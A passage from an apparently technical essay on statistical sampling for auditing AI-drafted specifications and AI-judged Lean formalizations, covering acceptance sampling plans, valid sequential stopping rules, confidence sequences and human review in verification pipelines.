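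One original requirement claimed that a certain error term is at most C|z|^(m+1), with the same constant C for every m and every z in the unit disk. For the function e^z and m = 1, the error term is |z|, so the claim requires |z| ≤ C|z|², which no constant C satisfies for all z near zero. Several AI judges had correctly called the Lean version faithful to the original. Changing only the Lean clause would have left the original requirement wrong for whoever used it next.

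An error in a specification for a general-purpose AI assistant may come from the intent behind it. If one reader thinks a rule permits too much and another thinks it permits too little, redrafting won't help until somebody decides what the assistant should do.

### A fresh sample after the repair

Once the team has corrected the 26 clauses, its old sample contains no known errors, but an average of 41 wrong clauses remain in the specification. The old sample supports the estimate of 45 remaining errors only as long as nothing else changes. If the drafting model rewrites other clauses, or somebody changes a definition those clauses use, the sample no longer represents the current specification.

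The fresh sample has to come from the whole revised specification. People should also read every repaired clause, since a repair can introduce a new error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. The AI reviewer's error rates therefore have to be measured again when the drafting model changes.

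Repairing and resampling until a sample comes back clean makes a bad specification more likely to pass. Some legal teams use the same approach when they search for documents relevant to a case. They sample the documents they haven't read, and if they find a relevant one, they resume the search and sample again later. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this process tends to stop when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is. If a bad specification has a 5% chance of passing each test and the repairs don't improve it, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

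The team can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it among the tests in advance, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. If readers catch every error, a single test at 5% risk needs 99 clean checks to show that fewer than 3% of clauses are wrong. With the risk divided, the first test needs 122 clean checks and the second needs 144, so a team with 200 checks doesn't have enough for both.

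Such a team should finish its repairs before the only test that can lead to acceptance. Earlier checks that serve only to find errors don't use up any of the 5%. The team might read the 100 flagged clauses, repair the errors it finds, and then use the other half of its budget to read 80 fresh clauses and 20 planted errors. If all 80 fresh clauses appear right, the test supports only a modest claim about the repaired specification, with a limit of 35 wrong clauses in 1,000, or 50 if the readers catch only 70% of errors.

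### Double sampling

A team can also reduce its reading by checking a small sample first, then deciding whether it needs a larger one. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes some plans in which the inspector may accept the lot, reject it, or take another sample and decide again. A double plan allows one further sample, while a sequential plan can allow a decision after every item.

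*Double Sampling Plan* (1991), from a US Department of Defense manual, gives ready-made sample sizes and pass limits. For a lot of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector checks 34. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 34, and the lot passes if at most three of the 68 are defective.

This plan is meant to reject a lot at least 90% of the time when 10% of its items are defective. If readers caught every error, a specification with 10% wrong clauses would pass about 9% of the time. If they caught only 70% of the wrong clauses, they would see just 7% of clauses as wrong, and the specification would pass about 31% of the time. A team that copies a factory plan without adjusting it for missed errors takes more than three times the intended risk.

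The plan reduces reading because it often reaches a decision after the first 34 clauses. If 3% of clauses are wrong and readers make no mistakes, it takes about 55 checks on average and passes the specification 86% of the time. That pass rate is reasonable if the limit is 10% wrong clauses, but the plan is useless for a team that wants to keep errors below 3%.

Joining two valid single tests does not make a valid double plan. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* illustrates this with a legal search that should have found at least 70% of the relevant documents. One valid test samples 100 relevant documents and requires the search to have found at least 80 of them. Another samples 400 and requires at least 300. If a team runs the second test whenever a search fails the first, a poor search gets two chances to pass.

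Dimm sets the boundaries for all stages together. His plan calls for checking 25 relevant documents, then 50, 100, 200 and 400, stopping as soon as the result is clear. If the search has found 90% of the relevant documents, the plan requires about 50 of them on average. At 75%, the dividing line, it requires about 272.

Dimm also warns about tests that allow no errors, since changing a single borderline verdict can turn a failure into a pass. The team should settle borderline verdicts by a rule written beforehand, and the person who settles them should not know how their decision would affect whether the specification passes.

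### Reading until the result looks good

Suppose exactly 3% of clauses are wrong, and a team wants to show that fewer than 3% are. The standard 95% upper limit on the error rate falls below 3% after 99 checks with no errors, 157 with one, 208 with two or 257 with three. Each of these tests is valid if the team chooses the sample size in advance. But a team that checks more clauses each time it fails a test gets several chances to claim, falsely, that the error rate is below 3%.

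| Checks so far | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if this is the only test | Chance of having passed by now if the team reads on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 157 | 1 | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| 208 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 257 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

(These figures ignore the size of the specification and assume perfect readers.)

This can happen even if the team doesn't cheat or discard any results, because continuing to check until the numbers are favourable makes a pass more likely.

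### A stopping rule that stays valid

Some methods let a team look at the results after every check. The one below comes from the betting approach that Shekhar and colleagues use for financial audits. The team wants to show that fewer than 27 of the 900 accepted clauses are wrong. It reads the clauses one at a time in random order and keeps a score that starts at 1.

1. Before each check, the team calculates q = (27 − errors found) / (900 − clauses read). If at least 27 clauses were wrong at the start, at least this share of the unread ones is wrong.
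2. If the next clause is right, the team multiplies the score by (1 − q/6) / (1 − q). At the start, this is about 1.026.
3. If the clause is wrong, the team divides the score by 6.
4. If the score reaches 20, the team stops and claims that fewer than 27 are wrong.

Suppose exactly 27 clauses are wrong. The next clause is right with probability 1 − q and wrong with probability q, so the average multiplier is

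(1 − q) × (1 − q/6) / (1 − q) + q × 1/6 = 1

The score then stays the same on average, and it tends to fall if more than 27 are wrong. By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team looks at it. The chance of a false claim is therefore also at most 5%.

The rule takes 111 clean checks, compared with 94 for a sample whose size the team fixed in advance. In return, an error doesn't end the test. If the fiftieth clause is wrong and all the others are right, the score reaches 20 at the 175th check. The team can choose a number other than 6, but it must do so before checking starts. With a larger number, a clean run is slightly shorter, but an error adds more checks.

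The rule counts only errors that the readers recognise. If they recognise 70% of the errors in the clauses they check, the team should raise the claim from 27 wrong clauses to about 39.

A team that wants a running estimate instead of a yes-or-no decision can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives one for items that are either right or wrong. The method starts from a guess about how many items are wrong, and a bad guess widens the intervals but does not invalidate them. If the guess treats every number of errors as equally likely, 100 clean checks give an upper bound of 62 errors among the 900 clauses, compared with 25 for a sample whose size is fixed in advance. A guess that favours low numbers would narrow this gap.

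AI verdicts can make such intervals narrower. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use AI judges to choose which items people label. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. That is a fifth fewer, but still more than four times the running example's budget.

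The team also has to decide what happens if the score never reaches 20. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) simulated election audits that kept sampling until they had confirmed the result or inspected every ballot. A team limited to 200 checks can't read everything, so it should agree beforehand not to sign off if the checks run out.

### An AI pipeline that passes hard cases to people

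In Mei and Douglas' pipeline for mathematical functions, AI agents write the Lean statements, and an AI judge compares each one with the original formula. A second model translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and another judge compares that translation with the original. Software also evaluates the statement at sample points where possible. The check for contradictory hypotheses runs on finished proofs.

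When a statement fails a check, an agent repairs simple faults such as a wrong sign or a missing premise and runs the checks again. Other failures go into a file for human review. AI auditors go through that file first, fix any remaining simple faults and leave the hard cases to an expert. The pipeline logs every correction, which makes it possible to search for recurring faults.

This saves a lot of expert time, but people normally see only the failures. Of the 1,326 formulas the pipeline has stated so far, 641 have its "verified" stamp. For an experiment, people reviewed 100 stamped theorems and found 1 wrong, and 2 of another 40 were wrong. If the 100 had been a random sample of the 641, one error would give a 95% upper limit of 27 wrong theorems (4.2%). But a fixed rule selected them, and only from theorems with finished proofs, so this limit doesn't strictly apply.

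The error rate also depends on the material. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, 14 of the 153 statements that passed the checks were wrong (9.2%). With a single GPT-5.5 judge, 26 of 176 were wrong (14.8%), so the extra checks help.

Mei and Douglas argue that the AI auditors don't make the output less reliable, because every edited statement has to pass the checks again. But the checks are the same ones, and each new attempt gives a wrong statement another chance to get through. If the checks missed one wrong version in ten, independently each time, there would be a 27% chance that they approved at least one of three wrong versions. Statements that passed only after a repair should therefore form a separate stratum in any human sample.

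Statements with restricted domains also deserve a share of the human checks. Mei and Douglas say that the numerical check often misses a domain that is too narrow, just as test cases can miss an overly strict input constraint in a program specification.

### A framework with four human decisions

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives people more control over what a claim means. Before the tools run, a person states the claims and any readings that matter. The person later reviews the readings the tools used. After an audit compares each formal version with the original claim, the person decides what to do about any mismatch, and finally accepts or rejects the verdicts.

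The framework freezes the list of claims before the first tool runs, and every tool works from that list instead of copying another tool's version. If an ambiguity could change the answer, the tools check both readings. In a small test, one claim was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the tools disproved the claim that it is exactly 0.37 and proved the claim that it rounds to 0.37.

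This framework's response to a serious error is stricter than Mei and Douglas's. If the formal version differs from the original claim, the audit stops until a person decides what to do. If the tools produced a reading the person didn't intend, the person restates the claim and starts a new run, and the old run stays on record. This prevents anyone from quietly replacing a difficult claim with an easier one and keeping the earlier approval.

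People can also use the records to decide where to look first, such as at claims on which tools disagree or whose translation back into English matches only partly. But Eigner and colleagues concede that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the records will show no problem, and only a person who knows what the claim was supposed to mean will notice. In their implementation, a single AI model writes every tool's version, translates them back and carries out the audit, so a shared misreading is quite possible. They haven't measured how often it happens. Their test covered two claims and left out the audit.

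They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer, but don't say how large the sample should be or how to draw it. To estimate how many clean-looking claims are wrong, someone who knows the intent would have to read a random sample of the claims on which every tool agreed, starting from the original wording.
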